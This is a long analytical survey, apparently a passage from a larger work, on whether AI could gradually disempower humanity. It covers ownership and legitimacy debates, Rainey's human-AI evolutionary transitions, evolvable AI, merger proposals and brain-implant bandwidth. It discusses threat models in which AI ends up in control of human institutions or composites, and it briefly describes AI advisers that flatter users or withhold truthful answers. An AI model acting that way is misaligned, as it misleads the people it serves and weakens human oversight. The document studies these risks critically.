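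*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's title. It argues that the bottleneck is checking what AI has done, and that an economy that runs more AI work than people can verify fills up with output that only looks useful. People would then be missed because they check the work, decide what to aim for, and carry legal liability. Checking is difficult to keep up with. At Anthropic, for example, human reviewers see only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its software flags. Whether people stay necessary as checkers depends on how well AI can check AI. A firm can also save money by checking less and leaving its customers to bear the consequences.

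### Who would own the machines?

In the worked case, 940 of the 1,000 units go to someone other than workers. The critic on LessWrong thinks that by default they would go to capital owners. If AI systems earn no wages, their owners keep all the income from their work. If they do earn wages, competition among copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the AI systems' income at more than 50% and give the money to people. If every household owned an equal share of the machines, everyone in the example would be about ten times richer.

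Since few people own much capital, the critic expects power to concentrate among owners, executives and officials. That would be bad for most people, but it would not disempower humanity as a whole. The critic guesses that if developers learn to make AI do what people intend, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that does not do what people intend.

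In the comments, Kulveit replied that owners can lose control of what they nominally own. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the monarch's name, but the monarch now has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed. That is historically correct, but it doesn't refute Kulveit's main point that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

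Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who choose the wrong assets in a fast-changing economy can fall behind. The critic answers that AI systems could invest on their behalf. A commenter defending Kulveit pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally buy shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even with good advice. But the restriction favours the people allowed to invest, so it supports the critic's prediction of concentrated power at least as well as Kulveit's.

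Governments could spread ownership more widely. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource like land and sharing out the returns. The critic proposes that the state give everyone some money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision each year. A later government could still seize the funds, though, and people who could no longer support themselves by working might starve, as a pensioner might if she lost her pension.

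The objections about ownership mainly weaken the claim that everyone would lose influence. They do little to weaken the claim that most people would, much of which the critic accepts.

### Loyal advisers and the need for legitimacy

The critic finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could be disempowered, because they are few enough to negotiate with one another and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. Kulveit answers that the person at the top of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. A ministry's AI would work for the ministry rather than the minister, who might end up approving whatever it produced. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that leaders might give up control knowingly, accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Each leader who accepted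 this bargain would put pressure on rivals to do the same.

Ordinary people could have AI advisers too, and Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among their remedies. But a resident who challenges a developer's plans will face the developer's AI, which may well be more expensive. People might also choose advisers that flatter them. The critic, trying to make the best case for the paper, imagines companies that gradually stop offering truthful AI on certain topics because customers dislike its answers. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected but still thinks it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it and the companies' own staff would have strong reasons to want honest answers.

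Another possible protection is that governments need people to accept their authority. Kulveit and colleagues themselves stress that democracies rely on most people paying taxes and obeying laws without being forced to, and that even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services. This protection seems real but likely to weaken, because it depends on the state needing people's taxes and service. Citizens with no wages to tax and no posts to resign have much less to withhold. Legitimacy would still matter to the people who control the machines, as long as people do control them.

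Finally, the critic would leave most of the work on this problem until later, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and use AI to respond. Some of the change should be visible, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. But measurements help only if people can still act on them. A general strike, for example, would achieve little once AI had replaced most workers.

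### Left out rather than built in

In gradual disempowerment, people lose their say because the system can operate without them, whereas in the absorption that Ellul and Haff described, they lose it while working for a system that needs them. Someone who lives on state payments and has no part in running anything is not subsumed.

People inside a system can have less freedom than people outside it and still have more influence over it. In the rebuilt planning office, the two remaining clerks work on the system's terms, but if they stay at home, difficult cases pile up and some building work stops. The six who left are free of the system but cannot stop anything.

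The remedies also differ. Clerks who want to escape absorption would want the office to be able to run without the system. Residents who fear being left out have a reason to want the office to keep depending on people, even if the work is dull. Absorption can also lead to exclusion. Marx expected this to happen once work became mechanical enough. For example, the supplier of the planning system could use each decision the two clerks make to train their replacement.

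### Competing with human-AI teams

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, connect the two processes. They expect that people who work without AI will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. An architect who doesn't use AI would first lose commissions to one who does, and only later to a firm with no architects.

A team can distort human values even while it has a human member. Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about her circumstances, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. Their example is someone who cares about a forest and asks AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position and she sends it anyway, her action no longer expresses her values, even though she still has the right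 to comment. They looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that severe forms were rare.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people have fewer and fewer ways to influence institutions at all, but the two could combine. If teams that distort their members' values are also faster or cheaper, they will outcompete people who work alone, and more of the economy's important work will reflect values that nobody holds. Official employment statistics would not show this change, because people in these teams, such as the architect, would still have jobs.

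The order that Sharma and colleagues predict is plausible but will probably vary between trades. It fits METR's finding that researchers at Anthropic used the models mainly as assistants, but a translator of routine manuals may lose work directly to software. Where teams do come first, whether the human member keeps her job depends largely on what she contributes. A firm has a reason to keep an architect who rejects poor drafts and argues with clients. If she signs whatever the AI produces, the firm can later remove her because its buildings would be the same without her.

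## The view that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

An architect and the AI she works with are still separate partners. Her firm can replace either of them, and neither needs the other to reproduce. Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, asks what would have to change before natural selection could act on such a pair as one unit. Evolution has produced new units of this kind several times, for example when cells that used to live alone became parts of animals. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey describes the smaller units as having become "subsumed" within the larger ones. He uses the word in a stronger sense than Marx did, because the factory workers Marx described could still reproduce without the factory.

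### How a new kind of individual forms

Natural selection acts on any population whose members differ, reproduce and pass on their traits, if some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave. Biologists call such a population Darwinian. Honeybees form one, and so do their hives. Hives differ, and a successful hive gives rise to new ones, which resemble it because their bees descend from a single queen. Inside each bee, cells also vary and divide, and the cells contain chromosomes made up of genes. Rainey compares this nesting to a set of Russian dolls, and selection can act at every level.

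The layers arose through major transitions in individuality, in which things that had reproduced independently became parts of something that reproduces as a whole. The parts lost much of their autonomy, which in biology means little more than living and reproducing on their own. They lost it because a part's interests can conflict with those of the whole. A cell that divides without limit leaves more descendants than its neighbours for a while, but the tumour it forms may kill the animal and every cell in it. Animals whose cells limit their division therefore leave more offspring, and over many generations selection among animals strengthens these limits until most cells divide only when and where the body's development allows.

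In a fraternal transition, relatives join together, as when the daughters of a dividing cell stay attached and form a body. They share their genes and have few conflicts of interest, so the difficulty is getting the group to reproduce as a group. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as two microbes did in the origin of the complex cells that make up animals and plants. Each partner could already reproduce on its own, and the difficulty is getting them to reproduce together so that their offspring inherit the partnership.

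A union of humans and AI would be an egalitarian transition. The idea that society is becoming an organism, which would be a fraternal transition, is much older. *Human societal development* (Carmel 2023) traces it to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer and notes that several scientists have revived it since the mid-1990s. Rainey thinks such a transition is very unlikely. One society may conquer or outgrow another, but unlike hives, societies don't produce daughter societies that resemble them. A ruler could in principle create this kind of reproduction by assigning everyone to closed breeding groups and making the successful groups split in two. But individuals would gain by breaking these rules, so someone would have to enforce them forever.

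Any theory of these transitions has to explain how groups first came to reproduce. Selection among groups cannot explain this, because it cannot begin until groups reproduce. Rainey proposes that the environment can at first cause groups to reproduce, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines microbes in a pond that need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. Each reed carries a mat of cells descended from one cell that settled there. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat takes over its reed, so in effect one mat has died and another has reproduced. The cells have no ability to form an organism, but the spacing of the reeds makes the mats compete as if they were organisms. Mats of slow-growing cells that produce more glue may win because they last longer.

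Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. His colleagues grew mixtures of the two in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and used samples of about 100 cells to start two new communities from each of the other 30. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, the mixture survived for all 35 rounds. Selection between communities had overcome selection between cells, although the experimenters carried out all of the communities' reproduction. In mathematical models the strains later evolve interactions that keep the mixture steady even after the selection stops, but the experiment did not reach that stage.

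For humans and AI, laws and customs could take the place of the reeds.

### A part that comes from within

Unlike the microbes that formed the complex cell, AI has no separate history, because people made it. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore proposes that a transition can also begin when a lineage produces a new component from within itself, which parents then pass on to their offspring. In this autogenic transition, the combination comes to vary, reproduce and be inherited as a unit.

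Most of what lineages produce never leads to a new evolutionary individual. When a cell accidentally makes an extra copy of a gene, that copy may take on a new function, but it remains part of the same cell. Language changed how people think and cooperate, and every generation passes it on, but in Rainey's view it did not create a new evolutionary individual.

Transmissible cancers have gone further, becoming Darwinian populations that live at their hosts' expense. One began as a tumour in a single dog and now spreads from dog to dog, with its own mutations. Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have similar cancers. In experiments with microbes, exploitation by mutant cells has turned out better for the group. Under the right conditions, the cells that exploited their neighbours became the means by which the group reproduced, somewhat like eggs or sperm.

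All these breakaway parts were living cells, so the examples show that a new lineage can arise inside an old one, but not whether an artefact can do the same. Rainey also argues that people might not notice if one did, because they are used to thinking of AI as a tool. A tool seems subordinate to its maker, even after it has become part of how families or organisations carry on from one generation to the next.

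### Three routes

In Rainey's first route, AI becomes a lasting infrastructure that does not reproduce. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, imagine a worldwide system that advises people, mediates between them and learns from them. Large language models already broadly fit this description. Companies retrain them and keep the improvements, which resembles Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) adds that AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. It could therefore affect who has children and how many.

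But this infrastructure only persists, while the people who use it reproduce. The combination of the two has no parents or offspring, so selection cannot act on it as a unit. A river valley also affects which farming families prosper, without forming one organism with them. Rainey considers a borderline case in which institutions allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Human reproduction would then depend on compatibility with that system, and selection would come close to acting on the pair. He still regards the infrastructure as a scaffold, like the reeds, and not as part of a new individual.

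The second route requires AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages. People could then enter partnerships with them, as many plants do with bacteria. Such partners often develop conflicting interests. Beans and peas, for example, cut back supplies to root bacteria that stop providing nitrogen. Humans and AI lineages would need similar ways to punish or abandon a bad partner, and each side would probably keep some independence. It would also be hard to say what counts as reproduction while engineers decide which versions to copy.

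On the third route, parents pass AI on to their children. This requires a reliable rule that each child receives a system derived from the parents' own, but no implants or changes to human genes. For example, an assistant might learn over twenty years how a couple manage money, settle arguments and choose doctors. Their daughter would receive a copy, grow up with its habits, change it by using it and later pass it on. Families would then differ in their combinations of people and AI, and if some combinations raised more children, they would become more common.

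Rainey considers this route the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. He thinks it has already begun in a small way, since parents give their children old phones with the applications and subscriptions still on them. In the 2023 paper, he suggests that children should probably inherit the system from only one parent. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, come from the mother, and he expects that inheriting them from both parents would cause conflicts that harm the child. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter what parents pass on for its own ends.

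One objection is that families have always handed down tools. A hammer also affects how well its owner lives, and its design changes over time. Rainey accepts the similarity but replies that AI can learn from a person and respond immediately, so the two could come to depend on each other much faster. A family farm is a harder case for him. It passes from parent to child, differs from the neighbour's farm, responds to how each generation treats it and may well affect how many children the family can raise. If the family and its farm are not one evolutionary individual, then passing something on is not enough to create one. If they are, in some weak sense, then humans and AI becoming one may matter less than it sounds.

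### Why inheritance matters

The Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970, shows what the first route lacks. It divides the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

*Δz̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w* × *Δz*) ÷ *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. The first part is selection, measured by the covariance, Cov, which is positive if those with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second part is transmission, where *Δz* is the difference between offspring and parent, and E is the average over all parents.

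Let *z* be how far the human in a composite depends on the AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In an illustrative example, half the composites have a dependence of 0.2 and leave 1 offspring each, and the other half have a dependence of 0.8 and leave 1.5. Average dependence is 0.50 and the average number of offspring is 1.25. The covariance of the two is (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5) ÷ 2 − 0.50 × 1.25 = 0.075, and dividing by 1.25 gives 0.06. If offspring inherit their parents' dependence exactly, the second part is zero, and average dependence rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

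If the supplier resets every child's system so that all offspring start at a dependence of 0.50, offspring of the first kind are 0.3 above their parents and those of the second kind are 0.3 below. The second part is then (1 × 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.3) ÷ 2 ÷ 1.25 = −0.06, which exactly cancels the first part. The more dependent composites still leave 50% more offspring, but average dependence stays at 0.50.

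Inheritance can also be partial. If offspring keep half of their parents' distance from the average, dependence rises by 0.03. Selection can improve inheritance, as Rainey explains using his coloured bacteria. If only one in ten new communities closely resembles its parent, a community that passes on its mixture half the time will soon displace the others.

Most AI systems today are closer to the reset than to faithful inheritance. A company trains one model, supplies it to millions of people and replaces it for all of them some months later. The system differs between users mainly in its settings and its record of past conversations. The third route would therefore require parents to pass on these settings and records, and companies not to alter or delete them for decades.

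### Firms that copy themselves

Firms, like families, might pass AI on. Businesses differ and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce, because so much of their knowledge is in the heads of their staff. Rainey points out that AI could change this. Once a system contains a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone can copy it to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble the old one, and market competition could start to favour the firms that leave the most descendants.

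The supplier could copy the rebuilt planning office's data format, rules for unusual cases and training course to a neighbouring town, which would then hire two clerks of its own. Clerks who handled exceptions as the system required would stay, and those who didn't would leave. If offices with compliant clerks cost less to run, more towns would order copies of them. Compliance would then spread from town to town without affecting how many children any clerk had. Rainey similarly expects that such firms would select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

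Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops the idea by describing an organisation in which people and AI agents work together like colleagues and which can replicate as a whole. The AI agents learn from the staff and copy themselves, and the organisation hires people where it still needs them. Organisations that don't acquire enough resources cannot replicate.

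If these organisations outperform purely human ones, their members gain advantages they would not have outside them. A finer division of labour then makes the members more dependent on one another, and selection among organisations can favour still more dependence. Schönfeldt thinks this could start a transition without anyone intending it, perhaps in political and religious organisations as well. He calls his results preliminary, and they come from theory rather than observing firms.

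Franchises suggest that firms can copy themselves without AI, and also why this has not led to a transition. A hamburger chain's manual and training course reproduce much the same restaurant in thousands of towns. But head office decides where to open the next one and corrects any branch that departs from the manual. This correction works like the reset in the Price example. The chain grows as a single organism does, and its branches never become a population of parents and offspring. A company that owned all the copies of an AI-run office would have the same reason to keep them alike. For a transition to occur, Schönfeldt's organisations would have to be free to differ from their parents and to found others.

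People would also be easier to exclude from such a firm than from a family. In the third route, the composite cannot reproduce without people, because only they have children. A firm reproduces by copying software and hiring staff. If AI learned to do everything the staff did, the firm's descendants could operate without people, which is the exclusion Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Which part ends up in command

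Rainey's warning about command comes from the origin of the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. One, an archaeon, gave rise to the nucleus, which holds the cell's main store of information and regulates its activity. The other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes and works under the nucleus's control.

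He argues that in every known transition, the parts lose autonomy as the whole takes over reproduction. They don't lose it equally, since one part may come to coordinate the others. Selection favours wholes that do well, regardless of which part is older or which made the other, so control will tend to go to the part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. He concludes that in a composite of humans and AI, that part could be the AI. Humans would then be like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they had invented AI and started the transition.

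Rainey claims only that the lineage that starts a transition is not guaranteed to control the result. A single case in which the host kept control does not refute this, though the precedent, read literally, does support a more comfortable conclusion. Biologists usually regard the archaeon as the host and the bacterium as the newcomer, so the host stayed in control, and people would be the hosts of AI.

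The cell better illustrates how control might shift. Many genes from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion moved into the cell's nucleus, and the mitochondrion cannot live independently without them. In the planning office, knowledge of past decisions moved from the clerks' index into the system, and the clerks could no longer run the office without it. In both cases, the part that held the information came to direct the other part.

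Unlike bacteria, which could not insist on keeping their genes, people can see this transition coming and set conditions for the partnership. A council, for example, can insist on keeping its own records and the right to change supplier. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to use the study of past transitions to steer this one, so that they cooperate with AI and still keep their agency. Laws and contracts might ensure that they succeed, though evolutionary theory does not guarantee it.

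Michael Hochberg, Rainey's co-author and a biologist at the University of Montpellier, is calmer about the prospect. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes him as saying that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But the parts that lost their autonomy did not necessarily benefit. While a human hand is forming, for example, the cells between the fingers die so that the fingers can separate. Whether a similar loss would wrong a person depends on what autonomy is worth, which biology cannot settle.

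### How likely a transition is

A human generation lasts 20 to 30 years. In the Price example, the more dependent composites leave 50% more offspring, an enormous advantage by evolutionary standards. Even with this advantage and perfect inheritance, average dependence would take four generations, or about a century, to rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The software would have to stay recognisable throughout. The assumed advantage may also not exist. If people who relied on AI for company had fewer children, selection would reduce dependence.

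A company could achieve the same rise with one update. If every child's new system started at a dependence of 0.70, whatever the parents' level, the average would rise by 0.20 in a single generation. Selection would account for 0.06 of this, as before, and the company's decision for the remaining 0.14. If the update also reached adults, dependence could rise before the next generation. Design can thus change AI, and people's dependence on it, much faster than selection among families can.

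This makes a new evolutionary individual less likely, but subsumption is still a concern. Rainey's first route would not produce an individual in the biological sense, because nothing in it reproduces. It could still, within a few years, make people dependent on systems they do not direct.

A defender of Rainey could answer that design and selection often work together. Shepherds chose which sheep to breed, but the sheep still evolved, until many needed shearing. Firms also avoid the problem of slow generations, since a company can copy an office in weeks.

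In a paper of April 2026, the biologists and computer scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who helped found the theory of major transitions, raise concerns about AI that evolves by itself, which the second route would require. According to The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the open environment. A summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says such AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for chance mutations. The three researchers want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. They fear that AI would replace or dominate people, whereas Rainey's composites would still include people.

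The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of this kind would be dangerous but thought that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had exaggerated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This argument supports taking precautions but does not refute Boudry's estimate of how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a system has become able to evolve. Without such thresholds, neither side can easily show that it is right.

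Evolution might also act on something other than people, AI systems or pairs of the two. *Cognition spaces* (2026) looks at memes, which are words, ideas and habits that spread by copying, and raises much the same worry as Kulveit and colleagues about culture that no longer depends on people. But sharing an idea doesn't make a person and a machine one individual, just as sharing a cold doesn't make two people one individual.

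No human-AI composite yet reproduces in Rainey's sense. In 2023 he called such transitions "imminently realizable", arguing that a simple rule about copying devices would be enough, but he gives no strong reason why a society would adopt the rule and enforce it for generations. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried his paper, describes this line of enquiry as more speculative than the others in the issue. The newer paper is more careful. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that it sets out the conditions for a transition and does not predict one. The institute scheduled a workshop on the topic in Plön for November 2026.

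In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) responds to Rainey and Hochberg by asking what would make a human-AI composite think as one. Shi does not dispute their evolutionary argument but points out that a group can become a unit of selection without becoming a single mind, as many biological collectives have.

Shi describes five levels of integration between people and AI. At the lowest, a person can put the tool away without changing how she thinks. At the next, which is already common, AI organises information for her while she keeps her own goals and judgement. At the third, the two develop stable routines in which each shapes the other's next step. At the fourth, they build a shared record, so their later actions depend on their history together. The fifth would require a joint memory of events that both could revise, that carried over between different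 kinds of task, and that remained subject to the person's goals.

Shi says that nobody has established the fifth level, but suggests that researchers could test whether a person's recollections change the AI's record, whether the record then changes what she remembers or infers, and whether this carries over to planning and feeling. Heavy dependence without these effects would not count. Reaching the fifth level would not create an evolutionary individual either. A woman might share her memories and plans with an AI for forty years and come close to having one mind with it, but if the company deletes the record when she dies, the pair will leave no descendants.

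## The view that people should merge with AI

Rainey and Shi ask what would make a human and an AI system one unit, but neither argues that people should form one. Other writers argue that they should, because they expect AI to surpass human abilities and think people will fare better as part of it than beside it. By merger, some of these writers mean little more than constant close work with a computer. Others mean electrodes in the brain, and a few look forward to minds that don't need a brain.

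### Licklider's symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) made an early case for close union between people and computers. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree depends on a wasp to pollinate it, and the wasp's larvae live and feed inside the fig, so neither species can do without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would become as tightly coupled, and that together they would think as no human brain had ever thought.

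Licklider's evidence was a record he kept of his working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85% of what he counted as thinking time getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see the answer. He was also embarrassed to notice that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable. In a symbiosis, the computer would do that work, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. Licklider admitted that one man's record is thin evidence, but most researchers would probably recognise the pattern.

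Licklider distinguished this partnership from automated systems in which people did whatever engineers had failed to automate. He wrote that the people in such systems were there "more to help than to be helped", and he did not count this as symbiosis. The two clerks in the rebuilt planning office are in the same position.

Licklider also did not expect symbiosis to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider thought this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 might turn out to be 10 or 500 and should be the most creative and exciting years in history, but he did not explain what people would do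 after that.

### From partner to part

Gregory Stock's book *Metaman* (1993) describes humanity and its technology as a single organism. People are its cells, libraries its memory, and transport its nervous system. Stock expected people to begin merging with machines, and he thought the organism's growth would help it overcome floods and famines. This idea resembles Haff's technosphere, except that Stock welcomed it. One reviewer pointed to the wars in Yugoslavia as a sign that such an organism might still destroy itself.

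The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines in stages. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Merger of Biological and Non-Biological Intelligence*, the stages run from conversation with AI, through brain implants, to "uploading", the transfer of a person's consciousness to something other than a brain. The encyclopedia compares the result to the origin of the complex cell, which Rainey reads as a warning.

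Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is more worried about speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes remarks from 2018 in which he said Neuralink's long-term purpose was to make people "symbiotic with AI". He said that fingers are too slow and that people have a "bandwidth problem" (bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry per second).

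Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that the merge had already begun. Phones direct what people do and when, he wrote, while social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He thought a merge might involve electrodes, or might only mean that everyone became close friends with a chatbot. He feared that people would otherwise serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

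Altman still held this view in June 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). He has also said that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people". According to The Nation (2026), this is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay. The two are compatible if someone who merges with AI is still a person, improved by the tool, but that is disputed.

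He also wrote that the process probably cannot be stopped. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who promote moving beyond the human tend to describe it as both a contest and inevitable. If some form of merger is bound to happen, an argument for merging can only help people choose which form it takes.

### Three reasons to merge

Musk favors merging with AI because he thinks it would keep people capable enough to matter. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* extends this reasoning to humanity as a whole, arguing that people will struggle to maintain their "collective grasp on the world" without a faster fusion with machines. Merging would address Kulveit and colleagues' fear that institutions will stop needing people, if the human half still contributes something. Licklider's concession about the distant future suggests that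 people might eventually have nothing to contribute.

Altman argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team" whose members care about one another. But a close union does not ensure that they will. A tapeworm, for example, lives inside its host and does it no good. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. Before letting an AI system into their brains, people would need to know that it respected their aims, which is the problem merging was supposed to solve.

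A defender of Altman could argue, perhaps correctly, that the connection would help AI learn what people want, including things they find hard to put into words. But *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) notes that an interface might detect an emotion or a preference before the person has decided whether to stand by it. The same signal would be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell her something. Human and AI aims can also converge because the human changes, as Altman did when he moved closer to the algorithms. He wrote that he had a very hard time resisting what they wanted him to do, and that he was angry and unhappy more often than before.

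Stock and Kurzweil also think merger is desirable in itself, even if AI threatened nobody. Someone might want a new sense or a better memory just as someone else wants to learn the violin. *Homo Cyberneticus* (Rekimoto, 2019) proposes treating AI as an integrated part of a person and describes a system that needs no surgery. The system turns ultrasound images of the inside of the mouth into a voice. While the software learns to read silent speech, its users learn to shape their mouths so that the software can recognize their words. People find such things enjoyable and useful, which is a good reason to let them merge if they wish, but not a reason for others to merge. If merged workers outcompeted the rest, people who refused would soon lose their jobs, as Butler's mill owner lost his trade by keeping old looms.

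### What brain implants could do by late 2026

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain, and software translates it into commands. Some interfaces also stimulate the brain. Neuralink put its first implant into Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, in January 2024. *The Merge*, a profile by Vance for LIFE magazine, describes how a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew electrode threads into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Arbaugh had previously used a screen with a stick in his mouth, and the implant was meant to let him browse, send messages and play chess by thinking about where the cursor should go. The implant does the job of a mouse, and Arbaugh would still consult a chatbot through a screen, although Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain".

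Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. On 25 November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had permitted a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing on which a maker can base a request for approval (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, may be eligible. The company said it had had more than 30 participants to date. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant remains experimental and that Neuralink did not give the trial's size or length. Musk had promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery for 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Elon Musk*). The number of participants has grown more slowly than that promise suggested.

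Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French enthusiast site's digest of the company's publications, reports that participants have controlled computers, phones and a robotic arm, which one man used to feed himself. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. Threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after his operation, and Neuralink says its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 people. It also reports no serious adverse events caused by the device. All these figures are the company's own.

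University groups had comparable results earlier. According to Zheng and Meister, one implant decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute in 2021, and another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute in 2023. Jiang reports that researchers have since reconstructed some of the meaning of language that a person only hears or imagines.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, is at a much earlier stage. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes a plan to combine biology, devices and AI in interfaces with far higher bandwidth, but it reports no results in people.

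These results show that implants can restore abilities lost to illness or injury, but not that they can make a healthy person think faster or give someone a skill they haven't learned. Jiang doubts that stimulation could ever deliver a complete physical skill. A pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so that person would still need to practise.

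### Ten bits per second

Musk's argument depends on people forming thoughts faster than their fingers can convey them. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, tested this by estimating how much information people handle in a range of tasks. They measured information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They counted only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard.

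A very fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so at five letters a word the rate is:

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

At 10 bits per second, a person gets through 288,000 bits in eight hours, or about 36 kilobytes. A 3-megabyte photograph contains about as much data as a person gets through in 83 eight-hour days.

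The same method puts the implants on one scale with ordinary typing and speech:

| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, university implant (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink's best | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Attempted speech, university implant (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Very fast typist | 120 | 10 |
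| Lecturer at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 |

The figure for the average typist comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers that Zimmer (2024) describes in the New York Times. One of the implants is already faster than the average typist, but speaking is still faster. Neuralink also reports that several participants matched the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people average with a mouse, and that one exceeded 10. The table omits these figures because choosing a target with a cursor is a different task from writing English. Like the figures in the table, they show an implant performing about as well as the hand, but not much better.

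### Whether the limit is in the brain

If the hands were the bottleneck, people should do much better at tasks that need no movement. Zheng and Meister therefore looked at competitors who study a Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor has to take in 65 bits. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second, and took only slightly longer to turn the cube. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards reached about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that even with a wider channel, Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already handle. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

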